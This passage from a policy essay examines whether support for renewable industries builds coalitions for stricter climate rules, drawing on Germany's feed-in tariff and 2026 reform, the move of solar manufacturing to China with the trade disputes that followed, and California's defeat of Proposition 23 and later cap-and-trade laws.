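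Legislators introduced these rises without following a plan. *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann et al., 2014) found that they had repeatedly changed the solar tariff to deal with particular problems as they appeared.

### Who paid

Under the system Germany used in the 2010s, grid operators paid the tariff, sold the electricity on the wholesale market and recovered the difference through a surcharge on electricity bills. If a solar roof built in 2000 produces one megawatt-hour in a year, its owner receives €506. At a wholesale price of €40, electricity customers pay the other €466. They pay a similar amount every year until the guarantee ends, and each year's new plants add to the total.

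Households paid little for the tariff at first. Lauber and Mez expected the 2004 version of the law to cost the average household about €1.10 a month in 2005. But the Act didn't limit how many plants could claim the tariff, and a rush to build solar plants pushed the surcharge up from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the annual charge rose from about €126 to €184 before sales tax. Pahle and colleagues call this jump a "cost crisis" and report that it led to substantial public criticism.

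The crisis came as solar power was getting much cheaper. Pahle and colleagues say that it needed about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000 and that large installations cost "around 7 €/MWh" by 2017. The second figure is evidently a slip for €70 per megawatt-hour (7 cents per kilowatt-hour), because winning bids in the federal regulator's December 2016 auction averaged 6.9 cents. German customers were still paying for the expensive early panels that had helped to bring costs down, while people in other countries could buy cheaper panels without having paid for the early ones. Falling costs can therefore make later policy easier worldwide but harder, for some years, in the pioneering country.

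Energy-intensive companies complained that the surcharge made them less competitive, and the government exempted many of them. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, had at least a partial exemption. Pahle and colleagues report a widespread view that this kept heavy industry from turning against the Act. The exemptions also moved the cost to everybody else. If the exempted companies had paid nothing, other customers would have paid a third more than if everyone had shared the cost equally.

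In 2014 the government replaced the fixed tariff for larger new plants with a premium, which tops up what the owner earns on the electricity market. Small rooftop solar systems kept the fixed tariff. From 2017 the government set the premium for most large plants by auction. Companies bid for the support they need, and the lowest bids win, up to the volume on offer. Pahle and colleagues think these reforms were probably essential to sustain the growth of renewables. Hager and Stefes (2020), in *Resistance to Energy Transitions*, see auctions as a partial victory for opponents, who had argued that the surcharge fell hardest on poorer families and who used the change to slow expansion.

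Both accounts can be right. Auctions lowered the cost of each new plant, but they also let the government limit how many companies could build. They were also harder for small investors, because preparing a bid took money and the bid might lose. Hager and Stefes report that the loss of local control weakened some of the transition's most committed supporters, and that community activists now oppose some large national projects, even renewable ones. A reform can therefore make a policy more cost-effective while shrinking the group that supports it.

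In July 2022, with energy prices soaring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government cut the surcharge to zero and began paying the cost from the federal budget, through a fund that also receives Germany's carbon pricing revenue. This removed the policy's most visible cost from household bills, but renewable support now had to compete with other public spending.

### What the coalition campaigned for

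The tariff's history meets the three-part test for a real sequence fairly well. Utilities and the economics ministry obstructed stronger support. The 1990 law enlarged the wind industry and won it the support of machinery makers and metalworkers, and legislators enlisted both groups to pass the more generous law of 2000. It is hard to show that the first law led to the second, however, because a change of government in between could also explain it. The SPD and Greens started the 100,000-roof programme within months of taking office, after the conservative-liberal government had refused it for years.

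Green participation cannot explain everything that followed, since governments without the Greens set three of the six targets in the table. Angela Merkel's government adopted its target of 80 percent renewable electricity in September 2010, six months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, which often gets some of the credit. After the accident, her government closed several reactors and set an end date for the rest. Pahle and colleagues think falling costs were very likely essential to writing such a renewable electricity target into law.

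The feed-in tariff also survived a court challenge. In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled that it was not state aid, because the law made private utilities buy the electricity and no money passed through the state. A ruling for the utilities could have undone everything the coalition had won in parliament.

The full sequencing claim is that support for renewables leads to rules that make pollution costly, and the German record is much weaker on those rules than on the support itself. In 1999 the SPD and Greens introduced an ecological tax on electricity and on oil and gas products, but it left coal alone. In 2004 renewable firms and their allies defended the tariff against Clement, but he secured favourable treatment for coal in Germany's plan for distributing emission permits. Lauber and Mez name among the tariff's supporters several environmental groups that worked closely with renewable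 energy associations, but add that these groups contributed little to energy policy beyond promoting renewables.

Germany eventually put a national carbon price on heating and transport fuels. Parliament passed the law in 2019, and the price began at €25 a tonne in 2021. BEE, the federation of renewable energy associations, publicly favoured carbon pricing, which is some evidence that support for clean technology helped build a coalition for later regulation. But the bargaining suggests that parties and protesters had more influence than the industry. The government of conservatives and Social Democrats acted after months of mass school strikes and with binding European targets to meet. It wanted to start at €10 a tonne, and the Greens used their position in state governments to raise this to €25 in the upper house. Wind companies also had little to gain directly from more expensive petrol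 or heating oil.

The deal also reversed the expected sequence, in which subsidies build support for a later carbon price. The government used part of the carbon revenue to lower the renewable surcharge, so the carbon price helped pay for the subsidy.

The coal exit followed a similar pattern of bargaining. A commission that included utilities, unions, coal regions, scientists and environmental groups negotiated it in 2018 and 2019. Under the 2020 law, the last coal plant must close by 2038, and the owners of lignite plants receive €4.35 billion in compensation. The government thus bought the coal companies' consent instead of simply imposing the cost on them. Renewables supplied about 42 percent of Germany's electricity by 2019, which made it much more believable that the country could manage without coal. Cheap equipment and plants already in operation contributed more to this than lobbying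 by the plants' owners did.

Pahle and colleagues report anecdotally that the renewable coalition resisted replacing its tariff with a carbon price, which fits this record. BEE's support for carbon pricing is consistent with that resistance, because a company can welcome a carbon price on top of its subsidy and still oppose losing the subsidy.

### The dispute of 2026

The latest fight over the tariff began because Germany needed a new scheme that met European state aid rules by the end of 2026. The legal argument that had won in 2001 no longer helped, because the treasury was now paying. A draft from January 2026, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes, would abolish fixed tariffs for new installations and rely on two-way contracts for difference. Under such a contract, the state tops up the producer's income when the market price is below an agreed level, and the producer pays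 money back when it is above that level.

The economics minister, Katherina Reiche of the CDU, also wanted to end support for new solar panels on family homes. In Bayern Innovativ's *Reiche Unveils Plan to Restructure the Energy Transition*, she objects to permanent subsidies "at the taxpayer's expense", except for upgraded hydropower plants under 25 kilowatts. The cabinet approved the reform in July, and according to Deutschlandfunk's *EEG und Netzpaket* (2026) she called it a paradigm shift. The news service Clean Energy Wire reports that the cabinet still kept the target of 80 percent renewable electricity by 2030.

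The plan for small roofs met opposition in parliament. Nina Scheer, the SPD's energy spokesperson and Hermann Scheer's daughter, told her party's legislators in November that installations of up to 25 kilowatts would keep their guaranteed payments, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026). The solar association BSW Solar was arguing that a typical new system on a family home needs only 0.8 cents of support per kilowatt-hour, while the BDI pressed the government to stick to cutting costs, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany's renewables reform* (2026).

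On 30 November the governing parties announced a compromise. According to taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026), support for small solar installations will continue for another five years. The agreement also covers biogas and congested power grids. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Solarstrom, Biogas und Netzengpässe* (2026) notes that it came with reservations and that environmental groups, business and the Greens criticised it. After 36 years, solar owners and their allies could still delay a cut, though they did not win a permanent guarantee of support.

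A rule that imposed costs on households fared worse under the same government. A law in force since 2024 required new heating systems to run on at least 65 percent renewable energy. Many Germans thought it was expensive and bureaucratic, and in February 2026 the conservatives and the SPD agreed to reverse it and let homeowners install any type of heating again, according to AFP's *Germany ditches controversial 'green' heating law* (2026).

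## How solar manufacturing moved to China and what that did to coalitions elsewhere

Owners of solar panels could collect Germany's feed-in tariff wherever the panels were made. At first this hardly mattered, because Chinese factories made less than 2 percent of the world's solar cells in 2003. By 2013 they made about 60 percent, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020). ITIF, an American think tank, criticizes Chinese subsidies, but its history of the industry credits foreigners with much of China's early success.

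### Why production moved

Many founders of the big Chinese solar companies had studied abroad, several of them at a solar laboratory in Sydney. American investors put about $7 billion into Chinese solar firms between December 2005 and the end of 2007. The firms spent some of their money on complete production lines from German machine makers and sold panels to Germans who were collecting the feed-in tariff.

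Chinese cities and provinces gave solar manufacturers cheap land, electricity and credit. Local state-owned banks lent Suntech, for a time the world's largest producer, $3.7 billion at low interest between 2005 and 2012. After the 2008 financial crisis, as lenders elsewhere pulled back, China's state-owned banks gave solar manufacturers credit lines worth more than $40 billion. *Beschäftigung in den erneuerbaren Energien* (Fingerhut and Wink 2026), a study of German renewable energy jobs, reports that the biggest Chinese manufacturers could each make 1.8 to 2.5 gigawatts of panels a year by 2011 or 2012. Large European sites could often make only about 0.5 gigawatts.

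By then the world's factories could make far more panels than customers were buying. Panel prices fell from roughly $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to less than $1 by the end of 2012. The average was about 36 cents by 2020, and in 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents. Chinese companies were losing money too. In 2011 the median operating margin among a group of large, mostly Chinese manufacturers was about minus 40 percent. German electricity customers had paid for much of the early demand, and Chinese lenders and local governments also helped pay for the fall in prices.

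Researchers disagree about how much Chinese subsidies contributed. A team from MIT and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that a Chinese panel was about 20 percent cheaper than an American one in 2012. It attributed a sixth of the gap to subsidies and the rest to larger factories and better supply chains. ITIF objects that Chinese firms could not have built on that scale without state credit. ITIF seems right about how the factories came to exist, even if subsidies made up little of each panel's cost.

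Evergreen Solar, an American manufacturer, is an example of the Chinese financing that other governments were competing with. It borrowed less than 5 percent of the cost of its Massachusetts factory from the state. For a factory in Wuhan, it and its local partners borrowed two-thirds of the cost from two Chinese state-owned banks and did not have to repay anything until 2015. Evergreen closed the Massachusetts plant in 2011.

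### German factories and jobs

The job figures from Fingerhut and Wink include suppliers, installers and maintenance workers as well as factory staff.

| Year | Solar jobs in Germany | Wind jobs in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8,800 | 45,200 |
| 2007 | 54,800 | 87,800 |
| 2011 | 156,700 | 107,000 |
| 2013 | 70,200 | 144,100 |
| 2016 | 44,300 | 167,700 |
| 2018 | 42,000 | 130,500 |
| 2023 | 107,800 | 135,400 |
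| 2025 | 88,200 | 172,300 |

The panel manufacturer Solon filed for insolvency in 2011. Q-Cells, once the world's largest cell manufacturer, followed in 2012, and the South Korean company Hanwha bought it. Also in 2012, Sovello announced that it would lay off its 1,000 employees, according to DW's *Sovello stops production* (2012). In 2013, Bosch said it would stop making silicon panels. Much of the industry was in eastern Germany, where the replacement jobs were often in services and logistics, with worse terms.

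Chinese competition was only one cause of Germany's solar job losses. In 2012 the German government cut support for new solar plants by up to 30 percent, and annual installations fell from 7.6 gigawatts that year to 3.3 in 2013. Installers would have lost work wherever the panels were made. Manufacturing jobs were also far fewer than solar jobs overall. Eurofound, an EU agency for labour research, reports that they fell from 10,196 to 5,973 between early 2012 and early 2013, and The Local's *Solar energy jobs halve in two years* (2014) gives a figure below 5,000 a year later. These counts probably miss many suppliers, but they suggest that factories employed only a minority of Germany's solar workers even before most of the factories closed.

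A later attempt to revive production failed. Meyer Burger, a Swiss company that used to make machines for other panel manufacturers, began making its own panels in Germany in 2021. It stopped in March 2024 to avoid further losses, according to Solar Builder's *Meyer Burger closes Arizona site, files for insolvency in Germany*. Two German subsidiaries with 620 employees filed for insolvency in June 2025. They shut down that September after finding no investor, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss solar firm Meyer Burger ceases operations at German sites*. Fingerhut and Wink date the end of mass panel production in Germany to 2024.

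### Manufacturers against installers

Cheap imports ruined many companies that made panels but helped those that installed them. In 2012 the German manufacturer SolarWorld and its allies, under the name EU ProSun, asked the European Commission for duties on Chinese panels. Installers and developers campaigned against the duties through the Alliance for Affordable Solar Energy.

Meckling and Hughes point out in *Protecting Solar* that the Commission announced duties in 2013 although most of the European solar industry opposed them. Global supply chains had divided even the manufacturers, since companies that bought parts from China or sold materials there had reason to fear a trade war. Meckling and Hughes argue that these divisions weakened the industry, because officials who received contradictory advice could pick the position that matched their own, a practice the two call "interest shopping".

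The Commission soon settled with most of the Chinese exporters, who accepted a minimum price and a limit on volume. It ended the measures in September 2018. SolarWorld, which had led the campaign for the measures, had filed for insolvency in 2017 despite the protection.

In the United States, manufacturers won duties on Chinese cells in 2012, and production for the American market moved to other Asian countries. In 2017, Suniva and SolarWorld's American subsidiary asked for protection against imports from almost everywhere. The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), which sided with the installers, called the case an "existential threat", according to Inside Energy's *In A Solar Trade War, Who Wins?* (2017). SEIA forecast the loss of 88,000 jobs, one in three solar jobs. SupplyChainBrain reports that even conservative think tanks that had fought the solar industry for years sided with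 it.

The US International Trade Commission ruled in September 2017 that imports were injuring the manufacturers (Good Authority, *President Trump wants protectionist measures against Chinese solar power*, 2017). In January 2018 Donald Trump imposed a 30 percent tariff that would fall each year, which was less than the two companies had wanted. American solar employment fell by about 3 percent in 2018, far less than SEIA had forecast. Joe Biden later extended the tariff, which expired in February 2026.

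By 2022 the dispute had moved to panels from other countries. When the Commerce Department began investigating imports from Southeast Asia that year, a coalition claiming to represent the American solar industry advertised heavily in Washington, according to The Intercept (2022). Biden suspended any new duties for two years. Manufacturers including First Solar have since brought more cases, and in February 2026 the Commerce Department ruled against subsidised panels from India, Indonesia and Laos. Semafor reports duties of up to 143 percent.

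Both sides in these disputes wanted governments to support solar power. But a tariff keeps manufacturers in business by making panels more expensive, so it preserves the interest-group effect of sequencing while weakening the cost effect. Without protection, the cost effect spread worldwide, while the countries that had paid for the interest-group effect lost part of it. In the earlier invented example, the pioneering country drops back to −3 once its factories leave, and a country that had never subsidised anything could also reach −3 just by importing the cheaper panels.

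### The businesses that stayed

The example exaggerates the loss because it treats the factories as almost the whole industry. David Mooney of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory argued in Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry* that many of the 250,000 American jobs in panel assembly, installation and maintenance existed only because China had made panels so cheap, and that those jobs "can't be outsourced". In Germany, solar employment recovered to 107,800 by 2023 with very little panel manufacturing. Jobs running and maintaining renewable plants there also grew, from about 50,000 in 2011 to 80,000 in 2018, according to trade union figures in Clean Energy Wire's *Drop in production and installation cuts employment in German renewables sector*.

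Solar installers and their customers can defend a policy. Germany's November 2026 compromise, which kept support for small rooftop solar systems, came after mass panel production there had ended, so manufacturers can't have been essential to it. Installers also work in every constituency, while the factories were in only a few.

However, installers depend on a steady flow of new orders and can lose work within months of a subsidy cut. Developers of large solar parks are vulnerable too. *Solkraschen i Tyskland* (Colliander, 2026) reports that ten German solar and battery companies with revenue above €10 million filed for insolvency in the third quarter of 2026, up from two in the previous quarter. Four developed and built solar parks, three made batteries or storage systems, and three were installers or traders. The nine-month total fell from 16 in 2025 to 13 in 2026, but the companies were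 much bigger.

Evertiq's *Tysk solparksjätte ansöker om insolvens* (2026) reports that Enerparc has about 500 solar parks. The company had announced up to €1 billion of financing only months before its insolvency. *Why Enerparc insolvency is a warning sign for European solar's new reality* (Willis, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the failure "an earthquake". *Solarpionier insolvent* (Janzing, 2026) reports that the home-battery maker Sonnen filed for insolvency in October after years of losses. The insolvency of Varta, another large battery manufacturer, is less relevant because the company had lost a major customer, reportedly Apple, and its home-battery business is not part of the proceedings.

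Jonas Eckhardt, who compiled the insolvency figures for the consultancy Falkensteg, told journalists that finance was the bottleneck, as uncertainty about the reform of the renewable energy law made new projects hard to fund. Even before parliament votes, a proposed cut can thus weaken the companies that would fight it. Enerparc's existing parks can keep running under new owners, so the committed-capital effect survives the insolvency. The reported bidders include the private equity firms KKR and Partners Group. An investor that buys finished parks will want to protect their income but has less reason than a developer to campaign for new ones.

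Equipment makers don't always stay either. Chinese competitors eventually undercut the German firms that had equipped China's first solar factories. German makers of inverters, which convert a panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses, have lasted longer, and their exports still support jobs. Grid companies cannot move, but they earn their money from wires, so they have a clearer interest in grid investment than in a carbon price.

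Wind manufacturing lasted longer in Europe, partly because towers and blades are awkward to ship. German wind employment reached 172,300 in 2025, slightly above its 2016 peak, but it had fallen by more than a fifth between 2016 and 2018, mainly because of German policy. Special rules in the auctions that began in 2017 let citizen-owned companies bid without a building permit, so they won nearly everything and then often did not build for years. Permit procedures and lawsuits delayed other projects. Senvion, a turbine manufacturer, filed for insolvency in 2019, and all its German sites closed. Some blade production had also become vulnerable to cheaper labour abroad. The government had adopted the auctions when the wind industry employed more Germans than ever, so even a large manufacturing workforce at home did not protect the old system.

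### China's own manufacturers

China presumably now has the world's largest industrial constituency for solar power. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy puts China's share of every stage of panel manufacturing above 80 percent. The industry initially sold almost everything abroad, and China had less than 1 percent of the world's new solar installations in 2008. As European governments cut their feed-in tariffs, Beijing adopted its own in 2011, according to MacroPolo (2021). By 2013 China had nearly 30 percent of new installations.

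This sequence suggests that the industry's troubles led the government to subsidise demand. Lobbying may not have been decisive, because Beijing had its own reasons to rescue companies that owed so much to state-owned banks.

There is much less evidence that the manufacturers won stricter rules for polluters. Several heads of solar companies have sat in the national legislature or its advisory body, where they can propose energy policies, but much of the bargaining between Chinese companies and officials happens in private. One of the industry's most visible recent concerns has been its own price war, and in 2024 its national association urged members to stop selling below cost. China opened a national ETS in 2021 and has also kept building coal plants, but neither fact shows how hard the solar manufacturers pushed for regulation or whether they influenced it.

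### Rules to keep factories at home

In *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy*, Allan and Nahm (2024) interpret many of the industrial policies of the 2020s as responses to China's lead in clean-energy supply chains. Some include local-content rules, which favour equipment made at home. Governments hope these rules will secure supplies and create manufacturing jobs, and the factories could also build industrial support for later climate policy. Several American states had already offered extra incentives for local production under their renewable quotas, but ITIF found no significant results.

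The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 sets a target for European factories to meet 40 percent of the bloc's annual clean technology needs by 2030. Since the end of 2025, member states have also had to consider factors besides price, such as dependence on a dominant foreign supplier, in part of their renewable energy auctions. These rules came too late to help the solar manufacturer Meyer Burger, and they are too new to judge by their results.

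The United States combined a tax bonus for domestic equipment with much larger factory subsidies. Panel production grew, but from a very low base. CSIS's *Assessing the United States' Solar Power Play*, written during the Biden administration, puts American capacity at 26 gigawatts and China's at more than 1,000.

India has gone further by putting high duties on imported panels and requiring many projects to use models from an approved list that has in practice excluded Chinese factories. Its capacity to make panels passed 100 gigawatts a year in 2025, although many of its factories still assembled imported cells. The new manufacturers sold heavily to the United States, where First Solar and its allies then sought duties on Indian panels as well.

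## California's clean-technology investors and the defeat of Proposition 23

In 2010, California's clean-technology industry depended more on venture capital than on factories. That November, its investors helped defend the state's main climate law against Proposition 23, a ballot measure that oil refiners had largely funded. The vote matters for the sequencing argument because the investors were defending a law that imposed costs on polluters, whereas German turbine makers and farmers had mostly campaigned to keep their own payments.

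The standard account is *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (2013) by Biber, who also co-wrote the 2015 *Science* article. Biber argues that four decades of state energy policy had given many Californian companies a reason to support the law, or at least no strong reason to attack it.

### From appliance standards to AB 32

California was already regulating air pollution in the 1960s, and in 1974 it became the first state to pass efficiency standards for appliances. Regulators also changed how utilities earned money so that they could profit from helping customers use less electricity. Electricity use per person has stayed roughly level in California since the mid-1970s, while it rose by about half nationally. The state offered generous tax credits for renewable energy from the late 1970s. Its support for renewables faded in the mid-1980s and resumed in the late 1990s. In 2002 the state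 required utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017 and passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from new cars.

The Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006, usually called AB 32, required California to cut emissions across its whole economy to their 1990 level by 2020. It let the Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, choose most of the methods. The board planned an emissions trading system and a standard that would cut the carbon content of transport fuels by 10 percent. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's largest utilities, supported the bill. Chevron, the regional oil association and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

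Proposition 23 would have suspended AB 32 until California's unemployment rate had been 5.5 percent or less for four consecutive quarters. The rate was then about 12 percent and had met that condition only three times since 1976, so the suspension would probably have lasted many years. During that time, the board could not have adopted new rules under AB 32, and its existing ones would have been void. The renewable quota was a separate law and would have stayed in force.

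Voters rejected Proposition 23 by 5,974,564 votes to 3,733,883, or 61.5 percent to 38.5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 23, Suspension of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Law Initiative (2010)*. Party loyalty does not explain the whole margin, even though California is a Democratic state. The California Secretary of State's *Supplement to the Statement of Vote* gives Jerry Brown, the Democrat elected governor that day, 5,428,149 votes, about 546,000 fewer than the "No" side. In Placer County, near Sacramento, Brown won 38 percent of the vote, while 52 percent voted against Proposition 23.

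### Who paid for the campaigns

The "Yes" campaign raised $10.7 million and its opponents more than $31.2 million, according to MapLight, which tracks political money. About 93 percent of the "Yes" money came from oil companies. Two refiners based in Texas, Valero and Tesoro, gave two-thirds of the "Yes" total. Ballotpedia's *Donations to California's 2010 ballot propositions* lists final figures of $5.1 million from Valero and $2 million from Tesoro. Both companies refined oil without producing any, so they had no other profits to offset their losses if Californians bought less petrol. They had also invested in refineries for heavy, high-sulphur crude, which takes more energy to process and would have done badly under the new fuel standard.

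Donations to the "No" campaign are harder to classify. Ballotpedia lists donors who gave at least $100,000, using data from the state's campaign-finance database. Their donations total $30.8 million, excluding one obvious transfer between committees.

| Donors of $100,000 or more | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-technology investors and firms | $3.6 million | 12% |
| Thomas Steyer, hedge fund manager | $5.0 million | 16% |
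| Other wealthy individuals | $8.5 million | 28% |
| Environmental groups and foundations | $11.7 million | 38% |
| PG&E, unions, the Democratic Party and others | $1.8 million | 6% |

These shares are approximate because the list leaves out small donors and may still count some transfers twice. The first row is mostly $2.1 million from the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife and $1 million from Vinod Khosla, also a venture capitalist. It also includes Doerr's business partner Brook Byers, the rooftop solar company Sunrun and a small investment bank. The environmental row includes $3 million from the National Wildlife Federation and $500,000 from the Green Tech Action Fund, which is an advocacy fund despite its name.

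The clean-technology share depends most on how Steyer is classified. Biber puts it at 30 percent or more, apparently counting Steyer because newspapers described him as heavily involved in clean-technology investment. The California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, listed him simply as a hedge fund manager in *Big Contributors Fund Propositions with over $84 Million* (2010). His fund had also invested in coal. He could have made or lost money either way, so his donation is weak evidence of a business interest created by state policy.

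KQED's *Prop 23 Money Trail* observes that most of the large donations seemed to lead back to Silicon Valley. But many of the other individual donors had made their money there in computing, so their fortunes did not depend on climate policy. They included Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, and Wendy Schmidt, whose husband ran Google.

Clean-energy companies themselves gave little. Sunrun gave $200,000, less than half of PG&E's $500,000. In the last week of the campaign, KiOR, a biofuel company, and Clean Energy, which sold natural gas as a vehicle fuel, gave $20,000 each, according to MapLight (2010). Biber finds the industry's late and modest role "somewhat mysterious". One of his explanations is that Proposition 23 did not affect the renewable quota, which was worth more to wind and solar companies than AB 32 was. If so, the companies behaved like Germany's renewable firms, which cared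 most about the policy that paid them.

### Where the investors' stake came from

California passes the three-part test for a real sequence only if its earlier policies created the interests that defended AB 32. The evidence on venture capital seems to support this. California received $6.6 billion of clean-technology venture capital between 2006 and 2008, about half of the American total and five times as much as Massachusetts, which ranked second. Biber cites a survey of 41 investors in which 65 percent said that state renewable quotas had been important or critical to their decisions.

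But California receives about half of American venture capital in most years, whatever the industry. It had only about 16 percent of the country's clean-technology jobs, with 12 percent of its population. The state was therefore unusual mainly for its investors, who were there before the clean-technology boom. Doerr had made his name investing in companies such as Google and Amazon, and Khosla had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. High oil prices and federal tax credits also drew money into clean technology. The survey came from an environmental business group, and investors who want more support have a reason to say it works.

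State policy probably influenced which companies these investors backed. In KQED's *Prop 23*, Alan Salzman, a venture capitalist who opposed the measure, pointed to $9 billion of clean-technology investment in California since 2006, the year AB 32 passed. The figure shows how much money was at stake by 2010, but not how much would have been invested without the law.

The case for sequencing is stronger for the utilities. PG&E had invested in renewable energy and efficiency because state rules rewarded both, and it would have gained little from a return to the old system. California's three largest utilities all opposed Proposition 23, while in many other states, coal-burning utilities were among the main opponents of climate laws. Still, PG&E had already backed AB 32 in 2006, and its large holdings of hydroelectric and gas plants gave it an advantage under any carbon price.

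Biber also considers it important that Chevron and the Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed AB 32 in 2006, stayed neutral on Proposition 23. He suggests that firms had since invested in complying with the law and so had less to gain from stopping it. Chevron had told the state in 2009 that it had spent money on efficiency. Biber acknowledges that these businesses may instead have expected the measure to lose and preferred to lobby elsewhere. Chevron's other donations that autumn make this second explanation more plausible.

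### Proposition 26

On the same day, Californians passed Proposition 26 by 52.5 percent to 47.5. It reclassified many government fees as taxes, so the legislature could impose them only with a two-thirds majority. Environmental groups opposed it because fees on polluters pay for many environmental programmes. Firger (2010), a climate lawyer at Columbia University, asked whether it could undermine the regulations voters had just saved.

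Chevron gave $3.75 million to the campaign for Proposition 26 and against Proposition 25, a budget measure. ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Shell, the Chamber of Commerce, and alcohol and tobacco companies also contributed. The large oil companies thus avoided an unpopular attack on AB 32 while paying for a measure that could make later climate policy harder. By late October, supporters of Proposition 26 had raised more than $17.7 million and opponents about $6.5 million, according to MapLight (2010). Doerr gave $400,000 to oppose it less than a week before the vote.

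Money and organisation could explain the two results, but they do not explain the defeat of Proposition 21 on the same ballot. The same voters sided with environmental groups when those groups had three times as much money as their opponents, and against them when they had about a third as much. Proposition 21 would have charged drivers $18 a year to pay for state parks. Its supporters raised more than $6 million and faced almost no organised spending, yet 57 percent voted against it. Voters may have disliked fees in a recession, and they did not see AB 32 as a fee.

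### Whether the measure would have lost anyway

Proposition 23 was already struggling before most of the clean-technology money arrived in late September and October. A Field Poll in early summer found 48 percent against it and 36 percent in favour. A July survey quoted in California Choices' *Proposition 23 (2010)* found that 67 percent of Californians supported the emissions target in AB 32. But in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Battle over Proposition 23 gets airborne* (2010) reported 40 percent in favour and 38 percent against. Another poll from about that time, also quoted by California Choices, still had opponents 11 points ahead. By October, the Los Angeles Times' own poll had opponents ahead by 48 percent to 37.

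Even without the investors' $3.6 million, shown in the table's first row, the "No" side would have had about $27.6 million, more than two and a half times what the "Yes" side raised. Without Steyer's money as well, it would still have had twice as much as the "Yes" side. Undecided voters also tend to reject ballot measures, which favoured the "No" side.

Other groups did much of the campaigning. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 23 battle marks new era in environmental politics* (2010) describes union canvassers, 60 hospitals and health groups that contacted their employees and members, and Sierra Club conference calls that reached 84,000 people. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor who had signed AB 32, publicly attacked the oil companies. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, was honorary co-chairman of the campaign. A coalition of more than 130 groups also canvassed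 low-income and minority voters, and one member credited this with a shift in the late polls, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. Nobody has measured the effect of this canvassing separately.

The clean-technology industry may have helped the campaign against Proposition 23 more as an argument than as a source of money. The campaign's own polling found that climate change did not persuade undecided voters, so it talked about Texas oil companies, public health and jobs. About 65 percent of voters believed that clean technology was, and would remain, an important source of jobs in California. However, an official forecast in the voter guide predicted that suspending the state's climate law would probably bring a modest net increase in economic activity. A promise of green jobs would have been harder to defend against that forecast if California had not had a visible clean-technology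 industry.

County results give this idea only limited support. In Biber's statistical analysis, the amount of renewable energy a county produced was unrelated to its vote, and party preference was by far the best predictor. Emissions per person were also unrelated to the vote, although members of Congress from high-emission districts had been less likely to support climate legislation in 2009. Biber thinks voters took local businesses' silence as a sign that AB 32 was no threat to them. That is plausible, but county averages cannot show why individuals voted as they did.

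Proposition 23 would probably have lost without the clean-technology investors, though perhaps by a smaller margin. It would have been much harder to defeat if Chevron, the utilities and the Chamber had joined Valero in backing it. Sequencing may have helped prevent that, but the evidence is that they did not join, which has other possible explanations.

### From defending the law to tightening it

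The defeat of Proposition 23 kept AB 32 in place but did not make it stricter. The investors had been less successful at imposing new costs on polluters. In 2006, Khosla and Doerr backed Proposition 87, a tax on oil extraction that would have paid for clean-energy research. Oil companies outspent its supporters, and 54.6 percent of voters rejected it.

The legislature passed stricter rules in the following decade, with uneven results. In 2015 it raised the renewable electricity target to 50 percent by 2030. The same bill had required a 50 percent cut in petroleum use, but legislators removed that part after a campaign by the oil industry. Cheap equipment had made the electricity target easier to accept. Pahle and colleagues report that the typical price of a large American solar plant fell by almost 60 percent between 2007–2009 and 2015. Petrol was still hard to replace because the cost of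 alternatives had not fallen as much.

A 2016 law, SB 32, tightened California's climate policy by requiring emissions to fall to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. Environmental and health groups and clean-energy businesses supported it, while the oil association and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Pahle and colleagues write that figures on green jobs and economic activity "helped galvanize support" for the 2030 target. By then many venture capitalists had left the sector after heavy losses, so the support came from a wider group than the investors of 2010. The legislature also passed a companion law that increased its oversight of the Air Resources Board and required the board to prioritize direct emissions cuts at large polluters, which environmental justice groups had demanded.

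SB 32 set a target without clearly extending the ETS beyond 2020. Brown wanted a two-thirds majority for the extension, because opponents could otherwise challenge the sale of permits as an illegal tax under Proposition 26. An appeals court had upheld the existing auctions in April 2017, but they were created under AB 32, which passed before Proposition 26, whereas a new law would be subject to it. To reach two-thirds, Brown needed moderate Democrats and some Republicans, which gave business a strong bargaining position.

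The legislature passed the extension, AB 398, in July 2017 with the help of eight Republicans. It kept the ETS until 2030, and this time the oil association and the Chamber of Commerce were in favour. The oil companies had obtained several concessions:

- Industrial companies, including refineries, kept a more generous share of free permits than the board had planned to give them.
- The state could not impose separate carbon dioxide rules on refineries and oil and gas producers that were already in the ETS.
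- Local air-quality agencies could not impose such rules on facilities in the ETS either.
- The board had to set a maximum price for permits.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped to pay for the "No" campaign in 2010, supported the deal. The Sierra Club's California branch and many environmental justice groups opposed it. The cap had to fall faster to meet the 2030 target, and the law reduced companies' use of offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts outside the ETS. But the law also took away other ways of regulating refineries. Oil companies had good reason to accept the deal, since the 2030 target was already law and the board could otherwise have pursued it with direct rules.

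In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that extended California's cap-and-trade system to 2045 and renamed it "cap-and-invest". The Environmental Defense Fund again supported the extension. Refiners and other manufacturers lobbied to keep their free permits, which environmental justice groups wanted to reduce. The law tightened the rules on offsets, so that using them would reduce the number of permits available. It left the main decisions about the future cap and free permits to the Air Resources Board.

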